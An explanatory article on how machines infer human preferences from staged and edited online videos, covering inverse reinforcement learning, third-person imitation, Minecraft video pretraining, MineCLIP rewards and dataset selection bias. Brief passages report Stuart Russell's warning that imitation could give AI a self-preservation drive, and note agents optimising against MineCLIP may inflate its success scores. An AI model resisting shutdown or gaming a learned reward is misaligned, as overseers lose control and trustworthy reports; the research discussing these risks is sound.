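# Inferring human preferences from curated and performative video demonstrations

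## What can a video of someone's behaviour tell a machine about what people want?

Preference inference means trying to work out what people want from how they act. AI researchers study it because nobody has written down, in a form a machine can use, everything a person would want from a household robot or a self-driving car. Dorsa Sadigh, a human-robot interaction researcher at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine that anyone on the street would answer "collision avoidance" if asked what they want from autonomous cars. But a car built to be extremely safe drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick.

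A machine can instead learn by watching people. Researchers call a recording of behaviour a demonstration when a learner tries to work out from it what to do, or what the person wanted. The internet has an enormous supply of videos that could serve as demonstrations. But people made those videos for other viewers, and often staged, cut and published them because they thought someone would watch. How much this matters depends on what the machine is supposed to learn.

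### Copying, goals, preferences and norms

In a two-minute clip titled "my morning routine", a woman walks into a tidy kitchen, grinds coffee beans, pours hot water over them in a slow spiral and drinks the coffee at the window.

A machine could copy the movement. It would then have a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation, without needing to know what coffee is for. Copying tends to fail when the surroundings change. If the mug is moved to the other side of the sink, a robot that has memorised the path of an arm pours water onto the counter. A machine can also copy motives that nobody meant to pass on. In a mild case, a robot that copied the woman perfectly would make coffee for itself rather than for a person. More seriously, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in November 2026 that AI systems trained on human data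 could learn self-preservation from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026).

Inferring a goal means working out what outcome the person's movements were meant to achieve. A robot that has inferred the goal can achieve it with a different kettle or a push-button machine. One demonstration is often not enough. At Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, a person showed a two-armed robot called Gemini how to put a fork to the left of a plate. The first demonstration did not establish whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table. A few more demonstrations resolved the ambiguity, Quanta Magazine reports. The coffee clip has a similar ambiguity that is harder to resolve. The woman may have wanted a hot drink or an attractive shot of one, and a hundred more clips of the same genre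 would fit both goals.

A preference is what a person would choose or endorse, which may differ from what the person does. The woman may prefer tea and be drinking coffee because a roaster paid for the video. A choice is informative only if we know what else the person could have chosen, and the clip shows hardly any of the alternatives. In an essay for Edge, an online forum for scientists, Russell imagines a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and so learns "something about the desirability of coffee in some circumstances". Kumar (2016) explains in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* that the robot is meant to learn how much coffee matters to the person, not to want coffee itself. Russell's robot has an advantage over a machine that learns from uploads because it lives in the house and can also observe the mornings when the owner drinks instant coffee.

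A norm is a shared expectation in a group about how people ought to behave in a situation, and the clip gives almost no evidence of one. Ten thousand morning-routine videos might establish that people who film their mornings mostly drink coffee, but that would only be a regularity, since nobody is criticised for drinking tea. Russell's comparison in the Edge essay is customary international law, which lawyers derive from what states customarily do when they act from a sense of obligation. A learner of norms needs some sign of the obligation as well as the behaviour, such as an apology, a complaint, or a guilty look. Russell treats learning norms as separate from learning preferences. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and says it is a misunderstanding to think the goal is to equip them with "ethics" or "moral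 values".

### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, and the machine finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function that would best explain it, using that function as a mathematical stand-in for what the person wants. Russell defined the problem in 1998, and in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for it, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal.

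One reason to infer rewards instead of copying movements is that rewards transfer better to new situations. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir call the reward function generally the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task. When the environment changes, for example because the mug a robot should reach for has moved, the machine can compute a new policy from the same reward.

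Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a toy world in which an agent keeps returning to one state. From there, its usual action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The agent may value the state it returns to, or it may just as well value one of the other two and go back only for another chance of reaching it. Similarly, a person who visits the same café every day could be going for the coffee or for the chance of meeting a friend.

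For this reason Ramachandran and Amir do not look for a single answer. They spread probability over all the candidate reward functions and update it with Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

R is a candidate reward function, and D is the demonstration, a list of the situations the person was in and the action they took in each. P(R) is the prior, the probability the learner gave to R before watching. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would have behaved this way. P(D) is the overall probability of the behaviour, averaged over all the candidates, and it only makes the results add up to one. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of R after watching.

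The likelihood requires a theory of how people turn wants into actions. The usual one makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α × Q(s, a, R)) / Z

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q(s, a, R) is the total future reward, scored by R, that the person can expect after taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. Distant rewards count for less than near ones. The notation exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Z is the sum of exp(α × Q(s, b, R)) over every action b open to the person, which makes the probabilities of all the actions add up to one. The parameter α measures how reliably the person picks good actions. The learner multiplies together the probabilities of the actions taken at each step of the demonstration to get P(D | R).

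Suppose that making coffee is worth 2 to the woman, going back to bed is worth 1, and she has no other options. With α at 0 she chooses at random, so the probability that she makes coffee is 50%. It rises to 73% with α at 1 and 95% with α at 3. A learner that assumes a high α will therefore treat seeing her make coffee once as strong evidence that she prefers it to going back to bed.

Researchers call this the Boltzmann model of rationality, after a physics formula of the same form. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which the Boltzmann model predicted human actions or let a machine learn accurately from human demonstrations. However, predicting what people do is easier than inferring what they want. A model can predict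 a performer's actions and still infer wants that the performer drops when the camera is off.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect as much reward as possible according to R, and that she follows a policy that does not change with time or depend on what happened earlier. Filming can violate both assumptions. If the woman pours again because the first pour looked clumsy, her second action depends on how the first one went. If she pours slowly because viewers like it, then R has to include the viewers, and a learner that considers only candidate rewards that concern drinks will infer that she enjoys slow pouring. The learner must also infer what she did before it can use the video, because D lists actions and a video contains only images.

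Ramachandran and Amir's own tests could not expose problems like these. They generated random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, and their demonstrators were software agents that had either nearly finished learning the task or planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. They could measure this because they had written the true rewards themselves, but nobody has the true rewards of a stranger in a video to check against.

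### Russell's proposal

Inverse reinforcement learning began as a technical problem, and Russell later made it part of a general plan for building safe machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a badly stated objective is dangerous. Russell proposes that machines should aim only to realize human preferences, but start out uncertain what those preferences are. They would learn these preferences from what people do, which Russell calls the "ultimate source of information about human preferences".

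According to the Edge essay, most of what people have "written, filmed, or observed directly" is data about human actions, and the quantity of it is a reason for optimism. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea beyond demonstrations. They treat comparing two options, pushing a robot away and switching it off as choices from which a machine can infer a reward function. By the same reasoning, uploading a video seems to be such a choice too. In the coffee clip, the upload may be more reliable evidence than the drinking, because whether or not the woman likes coffee, she wanted people to see her drinking it in that kitchen.

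In Quanta Magazine, Russell names two main difficulties with inferring preferences from behaviour: people act so far from rationally that their underlying preferences could be very hard to reconstruct, and those preferences change. Russell told Kumar that even a direct request is only evidence of what someone really wants and "not ground truth". InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Russell was describing machines that know exactly what people want as an unattainable goal. That is consistent with the original plan, in which the machine stays uncertain and keeps collecting evidence.

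For video, the harder problem is working out who the behaviour was for. Russell's preferred setting is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and a robot act together and only the person knows the goal. The person is aware of the robot and may try to teach it. A video-maker is addressing an audience instead, and what they want that audience to believe may not be what a machine should learn.

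### The person at the cash machine

Russell gives an example in which a person's behaviour is hard to interpret only because it is performed for an audience. Someone goes up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money, and an onlooker sees a person getting cash. Then the person takes a few steps back and repeats all of this. The onlooker may wonder whether this is a way around the limit on each withdrawal, but then notices someone with a camera and understands that the person is acting in a film.

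Bayes' rule reproduces that change of mind. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 1% of the people who use cash machines in the street are acting. Actors do several takes, so let the probability of a repeated withdrawal be 60% for someone who is acting and 2% for someone who is not. After the repeat, the probability of acting is

(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.006 / 0.0258 ≈ 23%

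The repeat has raised the probability of acting more than twentyfold, but the person is still more likely to be an ordinary customer. Suppose the same scene appears in a film archive, where half of the people at cash machines are acting. The probability of acting is then 0.30 / 0.31, or about 97%. Only the prior differs between the two cases. A learner that used the street prior in the archive would estimate only 23%. This is a case of misspecification, in which the learner's assumptions about how its data arose are wrong.

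The error affects what the machine does. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimizes its expected loss by acting on the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose cash is worth 10 to a real customer and nothing to an actor, who will return it to the props department. If the machine assigns a 23% probability to the person being an actor, it acts as if cash were worth 7.7 to them. At 97%, it acts as if cash were worth 0.3.

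An onlooker on the street can look for a film crew. Suppose the onlooker spots one 90% of the time when there is filming, and mistakenly thinks they see one 0.1% of the time when there is none. If the probability of acting starts at 23%, seeing a crew raises it above 99%, and looking around without seeing one lowers it to about 3%. Someone watching the published clip can't update their estimate in either way. The crew stood behind the camera, as film crews nearly always do, so not seeing them in the picture is almost no evidence, and the viewer's estimate stays at 23%. It may not even reach 23%, since an editor would normally have kept one take and thrown away the repeat.

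Classifying the woman in the kitchen as either performing or not performing is also too coarse. She probably does drink coffee in the morning, but she may have tidied up first, got out the good mug, or started grinding her own beans the week she started filming. A learner would have to assign some probability to each of these possibilities, and the clip alone gives little evidence to tell them apart.

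### From an event to a training corpus

A recording passes through several stages before it enters a training corpus, the body of data from which a machine learns. People act, with or without an audience in mind. Someone decides where to point the camera and when to switch it on, and someone edits the footage. The owner uploads it under a title or leaves it on a phone. The platform's ranking software and its viewers promote some clips and leave most others unwatched. Researchers then collect what they can find and discard what does not suit them. Any stage after the acting can introduce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some events are more likely than others to enter the data. Acting and editing can also change what the video appears to show.

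## How does an agent learn by watching someone else?

The coffee clip is a third-person demonstration, meaning it shows the woman from outside, usually to a learner with a different body, and lacks the record of actions that Ramachandran and Amir's method needs.

This creates three obstacles. First, the viewpoint is different. A coffee-making robot looks down at its gripper and the kettle, while the clip shows a whole person from across the room, so the robot's camera images will not resemble the clip even if it does everything right. Second, the body is different. The woman has five soft fingers, while the robot may have a two-pronged gripper and a shorter arm, and no command to the robot corresponds exactly to a turn of her wrist. Third, the actions are missing. The clip shows a kettle tilting, but not which commands the robot has to send to which motors.

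*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, lists three uses for videos of people: learning general visual features, extracting sub-goals, and inferring actions. Each requires a closer match between the person and the robot than the one before it. The methods in this section differ mainly in how closely they try to match the two, and in whether they learn a movement, a goal or a reward.

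### A reward for looking like an expert

In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) tried to train an agent to do a task using raw images of a teacher seen from a different viewpoint. The agent was not told which of its own views matched which of the teacher's.

They built on generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had published in 2016 for learners that share the expert's viewpoint. Ho and Ermon train two neural networks against each other. One is a discriminator, which estimates the probability q(s) that a state s came from the learner and not from the expert. The other is the learner's policy π, which changes by trial and error until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart:

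max over π, min over q: −mean_learner[log q(s)] − mean_expert[log(1 − q(s))]

The averages run over the states that the learner and the expert visit. Training adjusts the discriminator to make the total small, which happens when its output q is near 1 for the learner's states and near 0 for the expert's. A discriminator that is always right brings the total to 0. If the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 every time, and the total is 2 × log 2, about 1.39. The discriminator replaces a handwritten reward function by giving the learner more reward in states that look like the expert's.

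This fails when the teacher and the learner have different cameras. If the teacher's images have a grey background and the learner's have a black one, the discriminator can tell them apart by the background alone. It will then be right every time, whatever the learner does, so the learner gets no useful feedback.

Stadie and colleagues therefore split the discriminator into parts. A feature extractor F turns each image o into a list of numbers, σ = F(o). A classifier C uses those numbers to judge whether the behaviour is expert. Another classifier, V, uses the same numbers to judge whether the image came from the teacher's environment or the learner's. The aim is to find features that help C and are useless to V:

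max over π, min over C, V and F: Σ [ CE(C(σₜ, σₜ₊₄), y) + λ × CE(V(G(σₜ)), e) ]

Here y is the correct answer about expertise and e is the correct answer about the environment. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a classifier assigned to the correct answer. It is 0.22 if that probability was 80% and 1.61 if it was 20%. C receives two images four time steps apart, because a single image of a point halfway to its target does not show whether the point is heading there.

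The function G makes the features useless to V. It passes the numbers from F to V unchanged, but neural networks learn by passing corrections backwards, and G reverses the sign of the corrections going from V to F. So V gets better at recognising the environment, while F learns to discard the information V uses to do so. The number λ sets how much weight this gets in training relative to recognising expertise.

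The learner's reward at each step is the probability, according to C, that the pair of images shows an expert. The learner practises with this reward, its new attempts join the classifiers' training data, and the cycle repeats.

The method also needs footage of a non-expert failing in the teacher's environment, which a folder of polished coffee videos doesn't include. Without that footage, every image from the teacher's camera would show an expert and no image from the learner's camera would, so removing the information about the camera would also remove the information about expertise.

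Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks in a physics simulator. In two, a point or a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. The teacher's and learner's camera angles differed by about 40 degrees, the target changed colour, and the learner's arm was a different length from the teacher's. In the third task, the learner had to balance a pendulum, and only the colour of the pole changed.

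The learner found reasonable policies for all three tasks, although training was unstable at first. Removing the viewpoint information was essential for good performance on every task. Giving C a second image helped only slightly. Learning from first-person demonstrations worked better, as expected. A policy trained on first-person images and then run unchanged in the other environment failed badly.

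λ had to be chosen carefully. Too low a value left information about the environment in the features, and too high a value destroyed the information that C needed. Stadie and colleagues also tried moving the camera in the pendulum task, but the learner failed. They explain that the scene has no target point, so the viewpoint-independent features contained too little information. Without a landmark, a slanting pole in the image could be a falling pole or an upright one seen by a tilted camera.

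Four years after these results, *Learning by Watching* (Zhang and Ohn-Bar, 2021) was already describing such tests as toy settings. But the results still show that this approach learns a reward for resembling the expert. It counts whatever separates the teacher's successes from the failures as expertise. If the people who make good coffee on video all pour in a slow spiral, the reward will favour slow spirals, and removing the effect of viewpoint will not help, because the spiral is part of the behaviour.

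### Translating between cameras and bodies

Later researchers tried to separate the viewpoint from the rest of the image without destroying it. Shang and Ryoo (2021), in *Self-Supervised Disentangled Representation Learning for Third-Person Imitation Learning*, compress each image into two lists of numbers, one for the state of the scene and one for the viewpoint. During training, they swap the viewpoint lists of two frames that the same fixed camera took at different times, and a decoder must redraw both frames correctly. They also swap the state lists of two frames that different cameras took at the same moment. The decoder can succeed only if each kind of information stays in its own list.

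To train the lists, Shang and Ryoo need first-person and third-person videos of the same events, synchronised frame by frame, which hardly anyone uploads. After that, one third-person demonstration is enough. The learner earns a reward of 1 at each time step when its state list is close enough to the demonstrator's, and 0 otherwise. Because this reward compares the two step by step, the learner must also copy the demonstrator's timing. It would have to pour as slowly as the woman in the clip, and if an editor had cut out the wait for the kettle, it would need boiling water without any time to heat it.

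A robot learning from a video of a person has to account for a different body as well as a different viewpoint. In *Third-Person Visual Imitation Learning via Decoupled Hierarchical Controller*, Sharma, Pathak and Gupta (2019) separate what to achieve from how to achieve it. Their goal generator takes frames from a video of a person and the robot's current view, and produces an image of what the robot should see a moment later. A controller then computes the 14 joint angles that would bring the two-armed robot to the state in that image. They trained both parts on 8,260 pairs of demonstrations, in which a person did a task and someone then guided the robot's arms through it.

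In pouring tests with unfamiliar objects, the controller's average error was 8.1 when the researchers gave it perfect sub-goals, compared with 8.9 for a single network that did everything at once. The standard errors were 1.6 and 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The design is still useful here because the robot learns goals and can reach them in its own way, but it does not learn which goals matter. If the woman lifts her mug into the light from the window because it looks good on camera, the robot learns to treat a mug in the light as a sub-goal too.

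### Guessing which keys a player pressed

Differences in viewpoint and body cause almost no difficulty when an agent learns from videos of computer games, because it can use the same screen, keyboard and mouse as the player. The videos lack only a record of the player's key presses and mouse movements. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used this similarity to train an agent at OpenAI on uploaded videos of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and build things.

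They recovered the actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action led from one frame to the next. It estimates

p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

where aₜ is the action at time t and o₁ to o_T are all the frames of a stretch of video, including those after t. An ordinary policy has to choose aₜ from the frames up to t alone, so to imitate a player it must guess what the player intends to do. The inverse dynamics model can look ahead. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player pressed the key that opens it.

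To train this model, Baker and colleagues paid people $20 an hour to play while a program recorded every keypress and mouse movement. With 1,962 hours of such play, the model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly in recordings it had not seen, and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours, costing some $2,000, would have done nearly as well. The researchers then ran the model on about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to predict the actions it had inferred, by minimising the sum of

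−log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

over all the frames. This is copying on a very large scale. The policy learns how uploaders move, with no explicit account of what they are trying to do.

The 70,000 hours were filtered from about 270,000. Baker and colleagues found the original videos with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners", "minecraft survival guide" and "let's play minecraft episode 1". They rejected videos whose titles or descriptions contained words such as "timelapse", "animation" or "multiplayer". They then looked for "clean" footage, which showed survival mode, where players start with nothing, and had no logos, subscribe buttons or inset pictures of the player. Paid workers sorted 8,800 frames by these criteria, and the researchers trained a classifier on the results. They ran it on three frames per second, kept videos in which at least 80% of the frames were clean, and extracted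 the clean stretches that lasted at least five seconds.

"Clean" here describes the image, not how the person plays. Someone making a guide for beginners may play more tidily than usual and choose projects that are easy to explain. The filter keeps that behaviour but removes the face in the corner and the subscribe button, the clearest signs that the player had an audience. Excluding multiplayer videos also removes most of what players do to and for one another, so an agent can learn little about norms from the corpus.

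The trained policy could chop trees, swim, hunt and occasionally make a crafting table, the bench on which players make most tools. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further training on recordings of paid players building houses raised its output of crafting tables 213-fold. The researchers also took a version that had trained further on videos of the opening minutes of the game, and let it practise with a reward for each step towards a diamond pickaxe. It made one in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for paid players with the same objective. An agent that practised with the same rewards but had never learned from video got almost no reward, because it lacked the useful behaviour that the other agent had copied from uploaders and could use to explore.

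One result hints that the uploads may be unrepresentative. The policy kept getting better at predicting online play throughout training, but after seven of its 30 passes through the data it started getting worse at predicting paid play. Baker and colleagues suggest that paid players may play differently from uploaders, or that their recordings may look different. The second explanation seems more likely, because the policy improved at predicting a separate set of paid play after only a few steps of extra training on the house-building recordings. But nobody had told the uploaders what to do, and the researchers had asked most of the paid players to play as they normally would, so a difference in behaviour remains plausible.

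In a preliminary experiment, Baker and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the policy captions of what players said, which were available for about 17,000 hours of video. This made the agent weakly steerable; for example, when given the sentence "I'm going to explore", it travelled farther from its starting point than with most other sentences. The captions record what players told their viewers they were about to do, which is some evidence of their goals but also part of the performance.

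### Learning a reward from narration

Narration can also provide the reward. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, totaling 33 years of footage, and used some of them to train MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a short video matches a phrase such as "shear a sheep".

The training data were 640,000 pairs, each made up of a 16-second snippet and the words spoken during it. MineCLIP learns by telling the right words from the wrong ones. If s(i, j) is the score for snippet i with transcript j, the loss for snippet i is, leaving out a scaling constant,

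−log [ exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)) ]

The sum covers the snippet's own transcript and the transcripts of other snippets. If its own transcript scores 3 and two others score 1 each, the fraction is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of matching words and pictures and lowering the scores of mismatched ones.

An agent then practises a goal described in words. At each step, MineCLIP scores how closely the last 16 frames on the agent's screen match the goal, and the agent receives that score as its reward. Agents rewarded only for final success never managed to milk a cow, because they almost never completed the whole sequence by accident. MineCLIP's score rises as the screen starts to look like cow-milking, so agents are rewarded for progress before they succeed.

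Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP with reward functions they wrote by hand using information from inside the game. On eight tasks with a definite test of success, the MineCLIP agents also received a bonus for succeeding. They milked a cow in 64.5% of attempts, compared with 62.8% for the handwritten reward, and hunted one in 83.5%, compared with 48.3%. But they sheared a sheep in only 12.1% of attempts, compared with 52.3%. The difference across the eight tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), and Fan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reward are comparable. However, the test could have missed a large difference, because there were so few tasks and some success rates varied by tens of percentage points between training runs.

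Four other tasks, such as digging a hole and laying a carpet, had no definite test of success, so the researchers used MineCLIP to assess the results. Its assessments of 200 recordings per task agreed almost perfectly with those of human judges. But the agents had trained to get high scores from MineCLIP, and a model that is accurate on ordinary recordings can be less accurate on behaviour optimised to score well on it. The reported success rates of 91.6% for holes and 97.6% for carpets could therefore be somewhat too high.

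MineCLIP learns a reward, but a person still has to supply the goal. The model learns what it looks like when people talk about shearing a sheep, not whether anyone wants a sheep sheared. Narrators talk about the parts that viewers will find interesting and probably say little while walking home or sorting their chests, so MineCLIP has few words to associate with those activities. It also cannot distinguish doing a task from showing it off, because the same words accompany both.

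### Recovering the path of a hand

A physical robot needs actions suited to its own body, which differs from that of the person in the video. *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the paths of a person's hand and the object it holds, then searches for robot movements that make the object follow the same path. It uses ordinary colour video from a single camera, including clips from the internet.

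The reconstruction begins with an existing program that tracks the hand in three dimensions. Another program generates a three-dimensional model of the object from one frame. The researchers keep that shape fixed and estimate the object's position and orientation frame by frame, steering each estimate towards the one before so that the object does not flip or jump. They then use the size of the hand to work out the object's size and distance.

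The robot's fingers differ in length from the person's, and the video doesn't record forces, so copying the finger positions would not be enough. Instead, the researchers simulate the robot hand with realistic physics, try many sequences of movements, and keep improving those that move the object along the reconstructed path. Before each attempt, the simulator holds the object still while the hand finds a workable grip. During the search, it applies small random pushes to weed out grips that would fail if slightly disturbed. It also penalises attempts in which the hand loses the object when it should be holding it.

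Paliwal and colleagues' method succeeded on 71% of 655 reconstructions from everyday video, compared with 25% for the earlier method they built on. Success meant that the simulated object stayed on average within 10 centimetres and about 29 degrees of the intended path. On precise recordings from a motion-capture studio, the new method succeeded 81% of the time and the earlier one 72%, so the earlier method was evidently much more vulnerable to the errors that come with ordinary footage. The team also ran ten of the motions, including whisking, pouring and hammering, on a real two-armed robot.

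Such errors are hard to avoid with one camera. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that hidden fingers, uncertain depth and mistakes about the camera's movement can corrupt the robot actions that researchers derive from a video. *DONIC* (2026) reduces the problem by filming with several synchronised cameras, which is possible in a laboratory but not for a clip that someone has already uploaded. *VICAR* (2026), which teaches whole-body skills to humanoid robots from third-person video, preserves the points of contact as well as the poses, because many tasks depend on contact.

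These methods learn to copy a person's movements, including any flourishes, but they leave out some of the reasons for those movements. Paliwal and colleagues reconstruct only the hand and one object, and acknowledge that people's intentions also show in how their hands interact with the rest of the scene. If the woman pours slowly because there is a laptop beside the mug, the reconstruction includes the slow pour but not the laptop.

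The corpus also adds biases. The method works only where the hand and the object stay visible, and 83 of 2,000 clips sampled from an online collection passed the researchers' quality check. Of the 500 movements that people checked and approved, 16% came from videos made by generative models. No person performed those movements, so they are not evidence of what anyone wanted.

### Behaviour that no camera recorded

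Making features independent of viewpoint only partly removes differences of camera and body, and it cannot restore behaviour that was never shown. Stadie and colleagues' learner coped with a moved camera and an arm of a different length, but in the pendulum task, moving the camera destroyed information the learner needed. For real robots, viewpoint-independent features have not been enough to overcome the difference in bodies. Sharma and colleagues needed thousands of paired demonstrations, and Paliwal and colleagues needed a physics simulator.

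Removing the viewpoint can also remove evidence about preferences. Suppose the woman keeps turning her mug so that its handle faces the lens. A learner can infer that she is doing this for the viewers if its features include the camera's position. Without that information, it may conclude that she likes the handle at that angle.

The part about missing behaviour is much harder to escape, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let R₁ be a reward function under which the woman enjoys her coffee, and R₂ one under which she pours it down the sink as soon as the camera is off. Suppose both would lead to exactly the same clip with the same probability. Then

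P(R₁ | clip) / P(R₂ | clip) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

The learner's relative odds do not change. Features computed from the clip cannot help, because they are the same in both cases. A thousand more clips that end at the same point cannot help either, because each multiplies the odds by 1.

Klein, Weinberger and colleagues (2023), in *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how much this can cost. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the behaviour, and that each available perspective shows some linear combination of those features. If the learner matches the expert to within a small error ε in the perspectives, then

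|w · (μ_E − μ_L)| < ε / σ + ρ × diam

The left-hand side is the difference in reward between expert and learner. The vector w holds the unknown weights and has a length of at most 1, and μ_E and μ_L are the expert's and learner's average feature totals. The number σ measures how clearly the perspectives show the features they show at all. The number ρ is the largest weight that the reward gives to anything invisible from every perspective, and diam is the largest possible difference in feature totals between two policies. More careful imitation shrinks ε but doesn't affect ρ × diam.

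For example, suppose the reward is 0.6 for making coffee and 0.8 for leaving a clean counter, and the video shows only the coffee. Then ρ is 0.8. A learner can imitate the video perfectly, leave the counter dirty, and lose 0.8 of a possible 1.4. The formula gives a cautious upper limit of 1.13 (0.8 × √2), which is higher than the loss in this example.

A learner can do worse if the reward depends on combinations of features. Suppose one camera shows whether the woman pours, another shows whether a mug is under the kettle, and she puts the mug out and pours on the same half of mornings. A learner could match each camera's record by pouring on half of the mornings and putting the mug out on the other half. Klein and colleagues prove that with such rewards the relative loss has no upper limit, even if the perspectives together contain all the information about which features occur.

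A learner can reduce the loss if it can choose its viewpoint, which isn't possible with a finished clip. In an example from Klein and colleagues, a robot learning to chop vegetables sees the knife's movement best from the side and the position of the fingers best from the front. In one experiment, learners could watch a simulated arm from one informative angle and five useless ones. Those that chose angles at random failed, while the most successful favoured angles whose views differed most from the others. *EgoAVFlow* (2026) applies a related idea to a robot at work. It moves the robot's camera to keep the task in view, because copying where a person looked often works poorly for a robot.

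An agent that learns by watching others can keep track of what it could not see. Zhang and Ohn-Bar train a simulated self-driving car on the behaviour of the cars around it. They redraw the scene from above, shift and rotate it to the other car's position, and infer that driver's actions from the car's path. With ten minutes of driving data, their system completed 82% of the test routes in a standard benchmark, and with 30 minutes it completed 92%. Sometimes a parked vehicle hides whatever the other driver is reacting to, and the driver seems to brake for no reason. The researchers therefore add a map of the areas their own car could not see, which lets the system treat such braking with caution. In some cases they also replace the observed path with one that makes sense given what was visible, which improves the training data but removes the only sign that something was hidden.

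Practice can also fill some gaps. After watching videos alone, the Minecraft agent never smelted iron in the right sequence, but it learned to do so by trial and error. This worked because programmers had decided that iron was worth having and the game registered when the agent got some. A robot can't find out whether the woman in the clip drank her coffee by practicing with a kettle.

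## What do filming, uploading and editing leave out?

People seldom film themselves opening a refrigerator, and those who do have little reason to upload the video under that title. *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions* (Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues, 2017) contrasts reality with the "world of tagged things", the things people bother to name in a title, description or label. A search engine finds only what somebody has tagged. Direct searches for people using refrigerators and microwaves left HICO, a collection of photographs of people using objects, with only 59 pictures for refrigerators and 22 for microwaves.

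The examples that do turn up are often odd. *Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs* (Ignat, Burdick and colleagues, 2019) notes that a search for "drinking tea" brings up mainly unusual videos, such as dogs or birds drinking tea.

Text also leaves out what readers already know, which has long been a problem for researchers who train models on it. The phrase "people murder" is more common in writing than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe, and models trained on that writing wrongly treated murder as the more frequent activity. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for the same bias in the captions of online images. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images, they estimate that only 0.1% of captions describe where one thing is relative to another, 0.1% mention something that is absent,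 and 0.2% put events in order. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

Hardly anyone would caption a picture with something a person did not do, such as "she did not make tea". This omission matters most for preferences, because it hides the alternatives that people turned down.

Kamath and colleagues also tested models on these neglected skills. Open models scored on average 54 percentage points below people unless their training data covered the skills explicitly, and neither more data nor larger models fixed this. Newer models may do better, but additional captions still come from people who leave out the obvious. But annotators mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often for the same photographs when their instructions asked for this information.

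### Looking for ordinary behaviour in lifestyle vlogs

Earlier researchers dealt with the shortage of everyday footage by paying people to act out household tasks. The resulting videos had little variety. In one such collection, all 36 microwave videos show the same microwave. Fouhey and colleagues reasoned that people must open refrigerators in videos about other things, so they chose lifestyle vlogs, in which people show their daily lives under titles like "Daily Cleaning Routine!".

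The researchers ran 823 searches on YouTube, including "daily routine 2013" and "tidying bedroom", and took the top thousand results for each. This produced 216,000 different videos, of which only 23% were relevant. The others included gymnastic routines, product videos and people talking about their routines without doing them. A classifier using four thumbnails per video reduced the pool to 20,000. They split these videos at every cut and camera movement and discarded pieces shorter than two seconds, which left 572,000 clips from a stationary camera.

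More automatic filtering cut the collection to 139,000 clips by removing most of those in which people talked to the camera or asked viewers to subscribe. Finally, paid workers rejected adult content and clips in which nobody touched anything. The finished VLOG collection has 114,000 clips from 10,700 uploaders and runs for just over 14 days. It contains 296 clips of people using microwaves, although nobody had searched for any. Like the filters used on Baker and colleagues' Minecraft videos, these filters removed the clearest signs that the people in the videos had an audience.

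Fouhey and colleagues used VLOG to test a scene classifier trained on Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs collected and labelled by type of place. The right answer was among the classifier's top five predictions 85% of the time on Places365, but only 43% of the time on VLOG. Its errors included labelling kitchens as laboratories or ice cream parlours. Human annotators agreed on all of the VLOG pictures, so the pictures were not especially hard. A simple model trained on VLOG's own labels was right with its first prediction 70% of the time, though it had far fewer kinds of room to choose from.

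The kitchens in Places365 have clear worktops and the bedrooms have made beds, and the photographers stood far enough away to show off the room. The classifier's accuracy on VLOG fell from 66.5% when the nearest object was between 1.2 and 3.7 metres from the camera to 28.2% when it was within 45 centimetres.

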